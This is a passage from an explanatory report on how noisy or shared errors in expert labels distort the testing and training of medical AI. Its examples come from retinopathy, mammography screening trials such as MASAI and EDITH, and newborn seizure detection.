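When e is uncertain, researchers can calculate how large it would have to be to change the verdict. If the lower end of the measured interval is −L and the margin is Δ, an AI that passed would fail once e exceeded:

½ × (1 − L / Δ)

With a 5-point margin, a finding of non-inferiority holds up to a label error rate of only 2% if the lower end of the confidence interval is −4.8, but up to 20% if it is −3. Stutz and colleagues similarly repeated their analysis with different levels of trust in the dermatologists instead of choosing one.

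Researchers can use disagreement within the panel to make a first estimate of the error rate e. If two equally good experts err independently and agree on 74.5% of cases, each is wrong on 15%. The true error rate is at least this high, because mistakes that the experts share don't appear as disagreement.

Researchers should also vary the assumed rate of shared errors. A confidence interval with a lower end of −3 points passes with a 5-point margin, but the AI would fail if it shared errors with the panel on just over one more case in 100 than the human did. Few studies could rule out such a small difference without an independent check on the labels.

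The simplest precaution is to tighten the margin before the study starts, by multiplying it by 1 − 2e. With e at 0.15, a 5-point margin becomes 3.5 points, and the number of cases needed for 90% power roughly doubles, from 630 to almost 1,300 under the assumptions used earlier. The European Medicines Agency similarly asks, in its draft, for a stricter margin when researchers expect the comparator to perform differently from how it did in older trials. But a tighter margin protects only against random errors, since shared errors can make a worse AI look better than the human.

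Researchers can also directly test assay sensitivity, which is a study's ability to detect a real difference. Drug trials can do this by adding a third group on placebo. A diagnostic study could add a reader known to be worse, such as a trainee or an outdated version of the software. If that reader also passes the non-inferiority test, the study has not shown that the AI reads like an expert. This check would reveal labels too noisy to distinguish good readers from worse ones, but it would not reveal an AI that makes the same mistakes as the expert panel.

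### What to do with contested cases

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement, particularly when the experts themselves score low. They give more weight to performance on cases where the panel agreed, because a real difference is easier to see there. This treats agreement as a sign that the label is correct, which is wrong when the whole panel makes the same error.

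Some researchers go further and drop the cases on which experts disagree. The main objection is that those cases may matter most. A rule requiring unanimity would remove cases such as a skin lesion that might be a melanoma. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) uses the example of bone marrow samples, where experts disagree often enough to change some patients' diagnoses, and argues for treating disagreement as information instead of noise.

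Dropping disputed cases can also bias the comparison in either direction. In the earlier EEG example, it hid most of the AI's deficit. In the chest X-rays, it would have increased Gemini 3's deficit on support devices from 21 points to 26.

Keeping every expert's opinion avoids discarding cases. But if an AI's score on each case is the share of experts who agree with it, its average score is the same as if it had been compared with one expert chosen at random. With three independent experts who are each wrong on 15% of cases, the shrinkage factor is again 0.70, whereas a majority vote would give 0.88. A margin that suits majority labels is therefore too wide for this kind of score.

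Separate results also need enough cases in each group. If a study has 50 contested X-rays and the AI and the reader differ on 15% of them, the confidence interval extends almost 11 points either side of the estimated difference in accuracy. Even an AI that exactly matched the reader's accuracy would then fail a test with a 5-point margin. Researchers who want to test non-inferiority on contested cases have to recruit more of them deliberately.

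When experts disagree about a case, a better test, such as a biopsy or longer follow-up, is worth paying for if one exists, because it can settle cases that more opinions would leave split. Researchers should also run the same test on a random sample of the unanimous cases, since that is the only way to find mistakes the whole panel agreed on.

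## What a model trained on expert labels can learn

Developers use expert labels to train AI as well as to test it. During training, a model predicts a label for each case, and its internal settings are adjusted to bring the prediction closer to the expert's answer. It therefore learns to predict what the labeller would say, whether or not the labeller is right. A model can still outperform the experts who labelled its training data if their errors are random, but usually not if they all make the same mistakes.

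### Learning from random errors

Suppose radiologists label scans for tumours, and each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, whatever the scan looks like. In one group of similar-looking scans, 90% come from patients with a tumour. The radiologists will label 74% of this group positive (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Because most of the labels are positive, a model trained on them learns to answer "tumour" for every scan in the group. It is right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for each radiologist.

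More generally, if a share p of similar-looking scans show disease and the label error rate is e, the share with a positive label is e + p × (1 − 2e). As long as e is below one half, this share is above one half exactly when p is, so the best yes-or-no answer is the same for the noisy labels as for the true ones. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) describes this as a known result for two classes. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a version for any number of classes, which assumes unlimited data, errors spread evenly over the classes and a symmetric loss function. (A loss function is the penalty that training tries to reduce. It is symmetric if a prediction's penalties, added up over all the possible labels, always come to the same total.)

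In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a small neural network on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, for which the true labels are known, after changing some of the labels at random. The network misclassified 1.01% of new digits when trained with correct labels, 2.29% when half of the labels were wrong, and only 8.23% when 80% were wrong.

The network could learn from mostly wrong labels because the errors were spread over nine other digits. Among images of a 7, for example, 20% had the label "7" and about 9% had each of the others, so "7" was still the most common label. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) puts the tipping point for c classes at an error rate of (c − 1)/c, which is 90% for ten digits but only 50% for a yes-or-no diagnosis.

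A model also needs more data when its labels are noisy. Guan and colleagues calculated that 60,000 labels, 80% of them wrong, carry as much information as 1,148 correct ones. In practice, training on about 1,000 correct labels gave a similar result to training on the 60,000 noisy ones. By the same calculation, for a diagnosis with two equally common answers, a label with a 20% error rate carries 0.28 times as much information as a correct one, so a developer needs about 3.6 times as many labels.

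Random errors distort the model's estimates of risk too. If e is 0.2, radiologists label 20% of even the most clearly normal scans positive, so a well-trained model gives every patient a risk of at least 20%. A hospital that recalls everyone with a risk above 10% would recall everybody. The model still ranks patients in the same order, so its AUC against the true diagnoses doesn't change. The hospital could find the patients whose true risk is above 10% by using a threshold of 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 26%.

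### Errors in one direction

Experts' errors are rarely that even. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause vision loss. Three retina specialists graded photographs of the eye independently, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Judged by that consensus, each specialist had initially identified only 74% to 82% of the images with at least moderate disease, but had correctly cleared about 99% of the others.

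Suppose a model learns from labels with a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 99%, and the errors are otherwise random. If p is the true chance of disease among similar-looking images, the share with a positive label is 0.01 + 0.76p, which is above one half only if p is above 64%. With a threshold of one half, the model will therefore call an image healthy when the true chance of disease is 60%. A lower threshold would correct this, but developers need some cases with better labels to find the right one. When errors are more common in one direction, as they are here, *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives only an upper limit on the accuracy developers lose by picking the model that looks best on noisy labels.

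### Learning shared mistakes

In an invented example, two hospitals each have scans from 100 patients with tumours, 20 of which are small at each hospital. Radiologists at hospital A miss a random 20% of tumours, regardless of size. Radiologists at hospital B find every large tumour but, as a rule, treat the small ones as harmless. Each hospital trains a model on a very large number of its own scans, which show the tumours clearly. Neither model flags any healthy patients.

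| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Large tumours with a positive label | 80% | 100% |
| Small tumours with a positive label | 80% | 0% |
| Tumours the radiologists find | 80 | 80 |
| Tumours the model finds | 100 | 80 |
| False alarms, judged by the hospital's own labels | 20 | 0 |

The radiologists at both hospitals miss 20 tumours, but only hospital A's model learns to find them. Hospital B's model nevertheless appears perfect when each model is scored against its own hospital's labels, while hospital A's appears to raise 20 false alarms. More training data would only make hospital B's model assign higher probabilities to its wrong answers.

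A model can even do worse than the experts who labelled its training data. If each radiologist flags small tumours 40% of the time, a radiologist finds eight out of 20 on average, but a model that gives the more common label finds none, because that label is "no tumour".

In the retina study, a specialist reviewed 193 images on which the majority grade of three ophthalmologists differed from the retina specialists' consensus. In 69 of them the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, and in 63 of those their grade was one step too low. In another 39, the disagreement was over whether a mark was disease or an artefact, such as dust on the lens, and in 33 of those the ophthalmologists' grade was too high. Dust on a lens can leave the same mark on many photographs. A model can easily learn errors like these, because each kind has a visible cause and mostly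 shifts the grade in one direction.

### Better labels for diabetic eye disease

Guan and colleagues tested whether a model could make better use of doctors' disagreements than the usual approach, which trains a model on the doctors' average opinion. On the study's retina images, two doctors gave the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded the same image twice gave the same grade 70.7% of the time. The team trained a network on 126,522 images to predict the grades of 30 doctors individually, treating the remaining doctors as one. The network then learned how much weight to give each prediction.

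Predicting each doctor's grades separately and then weighting the doctors reduced the share of wrong grades on a five-point scale from 23.83% to 20.58%, measured on 3,547 test images with consensus grades from three retina specialists. Most of the gain came from the separate predictions, and the rest from the weighting. Training on true labels estimated by a statistical model reduced the error by only 0.09 percentage points. For the simpler task of detecting at least moderate disease, the AUC rose only from 0.971 to 0.975.

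Krause and colleagues trained a model on about 1.67 million images with ordinary grades and used 3,737 images with consensus grades to choose its settings, including the image resolution and the thresholds. On 1,958 new images, also with consensus grades, the model's AUC for at least moderate disease was 0.986, compared with 0.942 for the group's earlier model. They concluded that a small set of consensus grades can substantially improve a model.

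The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the consensus grades, because the new model also had more training images, sharper input and a newer network design, and the team did not build the same model without those grades. The team left training on consensus grades for future work.

There is better evidence that consensus grades help developers choose between models. When the team used the specialists' majority vote as the reference standard, higher image resolution seemed to raise the AUC for detecting mild or worse disease by only about 0.01. With the consensus grades, the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984. At the lower resolution, a microaneurysm could take up one pixel or less. A model gets no credit for finding microaneurysms that are missing from the labels, so a team with only majority labels might have decided that sharper images were not worth the extra computing.

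The majority vote had missed 25 of the 210 images with at least moderate disease (12%), about as many as expected if the three specialists missed cases independently. Discussion is good at correcting independent errors, but the specialists discussed only the images they disagreed on, so any mistake that all three shared stayed in the consensus grades.

### Training on patients' pain

A model can also avoid experts' shared mistakes if it is trained on something other than their opinion. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which was developed in white British populations in the 1950s. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from knee damage that the scale doesn't measure.

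In a study published in 2021, American researchers trained a neural network to predict patients' reported knee pain from X-rays alone. They trained it on 25,049 examples from 2,877 people (one for each knee at each visit) and tested it on 11,320 examples from 1,295 others. Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points. Adjusting for the network's score instead reduced it by 43% (interval 33% to 56%), to 6.1 points.

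The X-rays therefore contained signs of painful damage that the grade leaves out. The result also depended on the mix of patients in the training data, not only on the training target. A network trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the radiologists' grade did, while networks trained on diverse groups of the same size accounted for 4.9 times as much on average.

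If the researchers had tested this network for non-inferiority with the radiologists' grades as the reference standard, they would have counted its extra information as error. However, the network's score explained only 16% of the variation in pain, against 10% for the grade, and the researchers couldn't tell which features of the knee it used. Its training also still used expert labels, because it learned to predict the grade and 18 other radiological features as a secondary task.

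Gaps between groups can have causes other than a mistaken grading rule. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues found in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) that chest X-ray classifiers consistently missed disease more often in under-served patients. A model that copied a biased labelling rule exactly would show no gap when scored against labels made by the same rule, so copying alone is unlikely to explain this result.

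### Why outcomes are flawed targets too

Patient outcomes have their own problems as a training target, though they may seem more objective than an expert's opinion. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) describes several, including that outcomes are often available only for patients whom an expert selected. For example, a model trained only on biopsy results would learn little about the prostate cancers that radiologists overlook.

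Treatment changes outcomes as well. If emergency staff treat a very sick patient quickly, the patient may recover without a hospital stay. A model trained to predict hospital stays then learns that similar patients are at low risk, and a hospital that relied on it might stop giving them the quick treatment that kept them safe. If doctors wrongly expect a patient to die and withdraw treatment, the patient's death appears to confirm their prediction. It misleads a model trained on deaths as much as one trained on doctors' predictions.

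An outcome may also leave out part of what clinicians care about. Some American programmes have used the cost of patients' care to measure how much care those patients need. Black patients often incur lower costs than white patients with similar needs, so a model trained on cost can rank healthier white patients above sicker Black ones. Knee pain is closer to what matters to patients, but it depends on more than the state of the knee.

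### Combining experts with outcomes

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using expert decisions as labels where experts are consistent, and outcomes everywhere else. Usually only one expert has seen each case, so agreement can't be measured directly. Instead, they train a model to predict the experts' decisions and look for cases where the model's confidence is at least 95%. They then check how much each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions were given slightly more weight. If a prediction depends heavily on one or two experts, they don't count it as agreement.

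They tested the method on real emergency department records with 20 simulated experts. In the simulation, patients needed priority if they were later admitted to hospital, were in severe pain or were over 65, but the only recorded outcome was admission. The table gives each model's AUC for identifying patients who met at least one of these three criteria.

| Simulated experts | Trained on admissions | Trained on expert decisions | Combined |
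|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate except on younger patients without pain who need admission, where they guess | 0.796 | 0.544 | 0.858 |
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| All turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

The gain in the first row came partly from the simulation's design, because the simulated experts were very accurate on exactly the patients whom the outcome left out. In the last row, every expert had the same absolute bias. The method treated their agreement as evidence that they were right, and the combined model did much worse than the one trained on admissions alone. The team acknowledges that the data can't show whether experts agree because they are right. It suggests checking whether the combined model selects very different shares of each group of patients, which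 may point to a shared bias without proving it.

The researchers also applied the method to 46,544 calls to a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania. The recorded outcome was whether the authorities later removed the child from home. A model trained on removals alone gave too little priority to cases that investigators later confirmed or in which families received help. The combined model ranked those cases higher and predicted removals about as well. This result suggests that consistent experts can know something the recorded outcome doesn't capture, and it is better evidence for this than the simulation. However, the researchers could check it only for calls that staff had chosen to investigate.

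### When training and test labels share an origin

A shared mistake is hardest to notice when the same people, or people with the same habits, label both the training cases and the test cases. Suppose pathologists at one hospital call a certain kind of borderline biopsy abnormal, and pathologists at another call it normal. A test set of 1,000 biopsies includes 100 of these. An AI trained on the first hospital's labels has learned to call them abnormal, while the human comparator works at the second hospital. On the other 900 biopsies, the AI and the comparator each match either hospital's panel 95% of the time.

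The AI scores 95.5% and the human 85.5% against the first hospital's panel. The scores are reversed against the second hospital's panel. The AI therefore passes easily in one study and fails badly in the other, although neither it nor the human has changed. A pass at the first hospital shows that the AI imitates that hospital's practice well, not that pathologists elsewhere would accept its answers.

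Software that suggests labels to experts can create the same problem. *Are fast labeling methods reliable?* (Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues, 2020) asked ten pathology experts to mark dividing cells in images of skin tumours from dogs, first unaided and later by correcting suggested labels. The researchers had secretly removed 149 correct labels from the suggestions and added 149 false ones. The experts left between 71% and 84% of the false labels in place, depending on how convincing the cells looked. Working unaided, they had marked 14% to 26% of the same cells.

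Even so, classifiers trained on one expert's corrected labels averaged 90% accuracy, compared with 84% for those trained on one expert's unaided labels. Marzahl and colleagues suggest that the planted errors may have done little harm because they added false labels and removed correct ones in equal numbers. The score may also have been high because the suggestions and the test labels came from the same dataset, so an expert who accepted a suggestion also adopted the habits of the people who labelled the test cases.

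Developers can remove some of this overlap. Guan and colleagues did not train on grades from any doctor who had also graded test images. This prevented the model from learning those doctors' personal habits, but it also excluded their most expert labellers from training. Both groups of doctors still used the same five-point scale, so any flaw in the scale would have affected both training and testing. Tapani and colleagues, by contrast, had the same two experts, from one Helsinki hospital, label the recordings for both retraining and testing.

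Labels from experts at another hospital can show whether a result depends on local habits, but not whether the written criteria that both hospitals follow are right.

### Targets that change by convention

Written criteria can also differ between the images used to tune a model and those used to test it. In the retina study, the specialists judged swelling at the centre of the retina by looking for fatty deposits nearby. Some counted deposits within two disc diameters of the centre (a disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye), while the standard protocol allowed only one. Krause and colleagues used the wider limit for the images that set the model's thresholds and the narrower one for the test images. The model flagged 97 test images that were negative under the narrower limit, while the ophthalmologists' majority flagged 17. The gap is partly because the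 team had deliberately made the model very sensitive, but some of the model's 97 flags may have been correct under the wider limit.

By long-standing convention, abnormal activity on a newborn's EEG had to last at least 10 seconds to count as a seizure. In 2021 the International League Against Epilepsy dropped the fixed minimum. Its definition now requires only that the activity last long enough for a reader to recognise how it begins, evolves and ends.

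Suppose experts find 160 seizures under the old definition, and a detector trained on such labels finds 144 of them, or 90%. Under the new definition, the experts also count 30 shorter events, which the detector has learned to ignore. Its sensitivity falls to 144 out of 190, or 76%, although the recordings and software haven't changed. If the short events last 7 seconds each and the others 2 minutes, the new events add only about 1% to total seizure time, so a κ calculated second by second would barely change. Some detectors would also be hard to adapt. Tapani and colleagues' software analyses the EEG in 16-second windows, so a 7-second seizure fills less than half a window.

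## Trials scored by biopsy, follow-up and patient outcomes

An AI scored against expert labels gets credit for repeating the experts' mistakes. Researchers can avoid this if other evidence eventually shows whether the patient had the disease. In breast screening, they can check each mammogram reading against a biopsy or against what happens to the woman over the next few years.

For a biopsy, a doctor takes a sample of suspicious tissue and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. The pathologist's diagnosis is still an expert opinion, but it is based on different evidence from the radiologist's. A tumour that is faint on a mammogram can be obvious in the tissue, so the two experts have little reason to make the same mistakes. A biopsy can give the wrong answer if the needle misses the tumour.

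Doctors don't biopsy women whose mammograms look normal, so researchers follow these women and count those who remain free of cancer as healthy. Follow-up also reveals interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, often because the woman has noticed a lump. Some were visible on the mammogram, but others were hidden by dense tissue or grew later, so even a perfect reader would not prevent them all.

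### Cancers that only the AI sees

Studies of old mammograms favour the radiologists because women whom only the AI would have flagged were not sent for tests, as Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Researchers call this verification bias.

Suppose 80 of 10,000 women have cancer. Radiologists find 50 of the cancers. An AI that runs in the background flags 40 of those 50 and 15 that the radiologists missed, so it finds 55 in all and is more sensitive than the radiologists. Of the 30 cancers that the radiologists missed, ten are diagnosed as interval cancers (the AI had flagged five of them), the next screening round finds 15 (the AI had flagged eight), and five remain undetected. The table gives the sensitivity researchers would calculate with each reference standard.

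| Cancers counted | Number | Radiologists' sensitivity | AI's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by biopsy after the original screening | 50 | 100% | 80% |
| Those plus interval cancers | 60 | 83% | 75% |
| Those plus cancers found at the next round | 75 | 67% | 71% |
| All cancers | 80 | 63% | 69% |

When scored by biopsies alone, the AI appears 20 percentage points worse than the radiologists and would fail a non-inferiority test at almost any margin. The 15 extra cancers it detects also count as false alarms. The comparison favours the AI only after results from the next screening round are included.

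Sensitivity figures from studies with different follow-up periods are not comparable. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study, followed women for 24 months and reported a sensitivity of 63.7% for first readers. The UK study by Kelly and colleagues reported a first-reader sensitivity of 43.7% with 39 months of follow-up, which included the next screening round. The countries' radiologists and screening programmes also differ, but the longer follow-up alone would have lowered the UK figure.

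A drawback of long follow-up is that some of the cancers it uncovers did not exist at the time of the scan. If the AI flagged a woman over a harmless spot and she developed a tumour two years later, the researchers would count the flag as correct. Kelly and colleagues checked for this by comparing the places the AI had marked with the places where tumours later appeared. The AI had flagged 25.0% of interval cancers. It had marked the correct breast in 88.0% of those cases, but the tumour itself in only 58.1%. If the 58.1% rate held throughout the study, the AI had located about one in seven interval cancers.

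Follow-up also depends on women returning for later screening. Kelly and colleagues replaced most women who did not return with similar women who did. They acknowledge that this may have removed some underserved women, who find it harder to attend regularly.

### Standalone AI in the UK study

The study by Kelly and colleagues is one of the stronger tests of standalone AI because of its long follow-up. The AI was superior to first readers on sensitivity and non-inferior on specificity.

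The AI's measured performance depended on the reference standard. Of the 2,001 cancers, the screening programme had found 876 at the original visit, 336 were interval cancers and 789 were found at the next round. The AI flagged 91.3% of the cancers found at the original visit, or about 800, and a quarter of the rest, or about 282. If the researchers had counted only the cancers found at the original visit, those 282 correct flags would have been scored as false alarms.

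The results also varied with whether the radiologists had a woman's earlier mammograms. They could usually consult these, while the AI considered only the current images. Among women attending for the first time, who had no earlier mammograms, the AI flagged 7.1% and the first readers 11.8%, and the AI found slightly more cancers. On later visits, the AI flagged more women than the first readers did.

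Even with 115,973 women, the study was too small to test non-inferiority reliably in every group. Among women from the most deprived tenth of areas, the AI's estimated sensitivity was 7 points higher than the readers', but it failed the non-inferiority test because the interval around that difference ran from −10.3 to +24.4 points. There were only 21 cancers among women of mixed ethnicity. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a test with a 5-point margin needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

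In the prospective part, the AI ran in the background for 9,266 women at two London services. It usually returned a result within about 18 minutes, while the first human reading took a median of two days. Its AUC for ranking cancers above healthy cases was again 0.98. However, its threshold no longer worked as intended, and even after the reset described earlier, the AI met the team's target (flagging at most 2 percentage points more women than the first readers) at only one service.

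The prospective part can't show whether the AI found more cancers than the readers in current practice. It included only 73 cancers, the follow-up lasted three months, and nobody recalled women on the AI's advice.

### Letting the AI send women for review

ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish paired study, dealt with this last problem by using the AI's score, as well as the radiologists' readings, to select examinations for further review. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, any examination above a set AI score went to a consensus conference, where radiologists decide whom to recall, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination of readers would have sent to the conference.

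*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one radiologist with the AI detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (interval 1.00 to 1.09), and that the AI alone detected 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). The margin was a relative loss of 15%, so both were non-inferior. The data are compatible with the AI alone finding as few as 930 cancers for every 1,000 that two radiologists would find.

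Researchers can calculate the ratio of two sensitivities without knowing how many cancers neither method found. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found divided by the number that exist, and when both methods are used to read the same women, the second number is the same for both and cancels out. Researchers do need to verify the suspicious findings from both methods equally well.

A consensus conference only partly achieves this, because the radiologists can dismiss a suspicion raised by the AI. "AI alone" in ScreenTrustCAD therefore means that the AI selected which women the conference would discuss, but humans still decided whom to recall.

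In PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, the software displayed an alert when a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156. Those women had no further tests unless the second radiologist was suspicious, so the number of cancers among them is unknown.

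### MASAI

A randomised trial can avoid the problem by comparing groups instead of individual readings, so researchers don't have to know whether each woman has cancer. Random assignment should give the groups about the same number of cancers, including those that nobody can see yet. If one way of reading misses more of them, more should surface later as interval cancers in that group.

MASAI, the largest completed trial of this kind, randomised 105,934 Swedish women and analysed 105,915. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 with AI support and 52,872 with standard double reading. The AI sorted mammograms by risk. One radiologist read low- or intermediate-risk mammograms, two read high-risk ones, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial did not test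 AI alone.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the primary outcome, the interval cancer rate over about two years, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
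| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The prespecified margin was 20%, so the upper limit had to be below 1.20, and the trial narrowly passed. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. By the standard formula for a ratio, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper limit to about 1.21, and the trial would not have shown non-inferiority.

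The AI group's interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the trial passed only narrowly because the confidence interval was wide. Interval cancers are rare, and even a trial of this size produced only about 175. For the same reason, the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers (p = 0.41 for a difference).

Gommers and colleagues state the 20% margin in their abstract without giving a reason for it. The margin permits a loss similar to that allowed by the 5-point sensitivity margins in other studies, although it looks more generous. A 20% rise from 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women would be about 35 more per 100,000. Doctors diagnosed about 6.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the standard group, counting both screen-detected and interval cancers. A 5-point loss of sensitivity on that total would be about 34 cancers per 100,000 women.

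The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75 against 89), fewer were T2 or above in size or extent (38 against 48), and fewer belonged to the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these figures descriptively, without statistical tests.

### How much of the higher sensitivity is benefit?

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it is harder to interpret than the interval cancer rate. In a trial like this, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. Finding more cancers at screening therefore raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same.

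In MASAI, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the ratio as 1.29 (confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). If the AI group had had the same rate of interval cancers as the standard-reading group, 1.76 per 1,000, its sensitivity would have been 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%. Most of the rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and only about 2 points from fewer interval cancers.

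AI support led to 1.4 more screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women and only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, both groups probably had about the same number of cancers. Apart from chance, the remaining 1.2 per 1,000 are cancers that had not been diagnosed in the standard group two years later. Some will appear at the next screening or after it, and finding those early may help. Others would never have caused symptoms. Finding one of these is overdiagnosis, which harms the woman, who may have unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy.

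A biopsy can confirm that cells are cancerous but can't show whether the cancer would have caused harm. Detecting an overdiagnosed cancer therefore counts as a success in every measure of sensitivity based on biopsy.

MASAI's endpoints included neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez points out. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, considers the extra cancers found in the trial a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But a slow-growing invasive cancer that would never have caused trouble would also tend to be small and confined to the breast.

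The German PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women, gives more reason for concern. AI support was associated with 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women instead of 5.7. Of the extra 1.0 per 1,000, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal growths confined to the milk ducts, some of which never become invasive. Invasive cancers rose by 0.4 per 1,000, with an interval from −0.2 to 1.0. In MASAI, by contrast, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those in situ.

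PRAIM was also not randomised. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software, and they used it more often on mammograms that it had classified as normal. The raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the reported difference came from a reasonable statistical adjustment for those choices.

Data from the next screening round would help distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis. If AI support mainly brings diagnoses forward, doctors should find fewer cancers in the AI group at the next round. If the AI group's total number of cancers stays higher by the same amount for many years, overdiagnosis becomes the more likely explanation.

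### EDITH

A much larger British trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), is intended to collect such data. It is to include nearly 700,000 women at about 30 sites. When the government announced it in February 2025, the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that tests of five AI systems would start in April. But the trial began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. On 4 December 2026, The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* reported that recruitment had begun. EDITH has no results yet.

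EDITH's design is in its public registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025). The trial randomises clinic days, so all participating women at one centre on one day have the same kind of screening. A third of the days use standard double reading. On another third, the AI replaces the second reader. On the rest, the AI reads first and its score determines whether one or two experts read the mammogram. Mammograms with the highest scores always go to arbitration. At least one human reads every mammogram, so the trial won't test AI alone either.

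EDITH combines two kinds of test. It tests recalls for non-inferiority, with a margin of 2 extra recalls per 1,000 women that researchers agreed with patient and public representatives. This is far stricter than a 5-point margin on specificity, which would allow nearly 50 extra false alarms per 1,000. The comparison is not exact, because EDITH counts recalls after arbitration, which removes many of the false alarms that a single reader raises. If AI support found one more cancer per 1,000 women, EDITH's margin would allow only one more false alarm.

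For cancer detection, EDITH is a superiority trial. Its registered null hypothesis is that the groups differ by less than 1 cancer per 1,000 women. Taken literally, this means the trial must show that AI support helps find at least 1 more cancer per 1,000 women, not just more than zero. MASAI would have failed such a test, because its gain of 1.4 per 1,000 had an interval from about 0.5 to 2.3. The registration may be loosely worded, since researchers often use a figure like this only to decide how many people a trial needs.

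EDITH will also count women whose mammograms the AI can't process, such as those with breast implants. They receive standard double reading but stay in the group assigned to their clinic day. The heart-ultrasound study by Tromp and colleagues left out scans that its software could not measure. Including such cases gives a better estimate of the results a hospital would get.

According to the registration, recruitment continues until November 2028, and the main analysis will take place at the end of the trial, before interval cancers are known. The first results will therefore show whether screening with AI support finds more cancers and how many women it recalls. A final analysis, after more than three years of follow-up or a second screening, will cover interval cancers and the results of the next screening round.

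### Newborn seizures: more hours, but not more babies

A randomised trial can still depend on expert judgement for its reference standard. A trial published in 2020 tested a seizure detector called ANSeR in 264 newborns at eight hospitals in Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK. All the babies had EEG monitoring. For half of them, staff also saw the algorithm's real-time estimate of the probability of a seizure. Researchers still had to score the staff against experts' later readings of the EEG.

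Staff using the algorithm recognised 66.0% of the hours that contained seizures, compared with 45.3% for staff without it, a difference of 20.8 percentage points (confidence interval 3.6 to 37.1). But staff using the algorithm were no better at recognising which babies had seizures. Their sensitivity was 81.3%, compared with 89.5% without the algorithm, and their specificity was 84.4%, compared with 89.1%.

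Both results can be true because staff need to recognise only one seizure to identify a baby. Suppose a baby has seizures in ten different hours. If staff recognise seizures in four of those hours without the algorithm and seven with it, their score for hours rises from 40% to 70%, but they have identified the baby either way. The algorithm would improve the score for babies only if it helped staff identify babies they would otherwise have missed altogether.

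The result for babies is also imprecise, because only 32 babies in one group and 38 in the other had seizures. The usual formula gives an interval of about −25 to +8 points for the difference in sensitivity. The trial therefore did not show that the algorithm makes staff worse at identifying babies with seizures, and it could not establish non-inferiority with a 5-point margin.

Recognising more seizure hours could still matter, since doctors might treat a baby sooner or stop a drug that isn't working. But the trial did not establish that better recognition led to better treatment. It found no significant difference in the share of babies with seizures who received at least one inappropriate anti-seizure drug (37.5% with the algorithm and 31.6% without).

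### From agreement to better health

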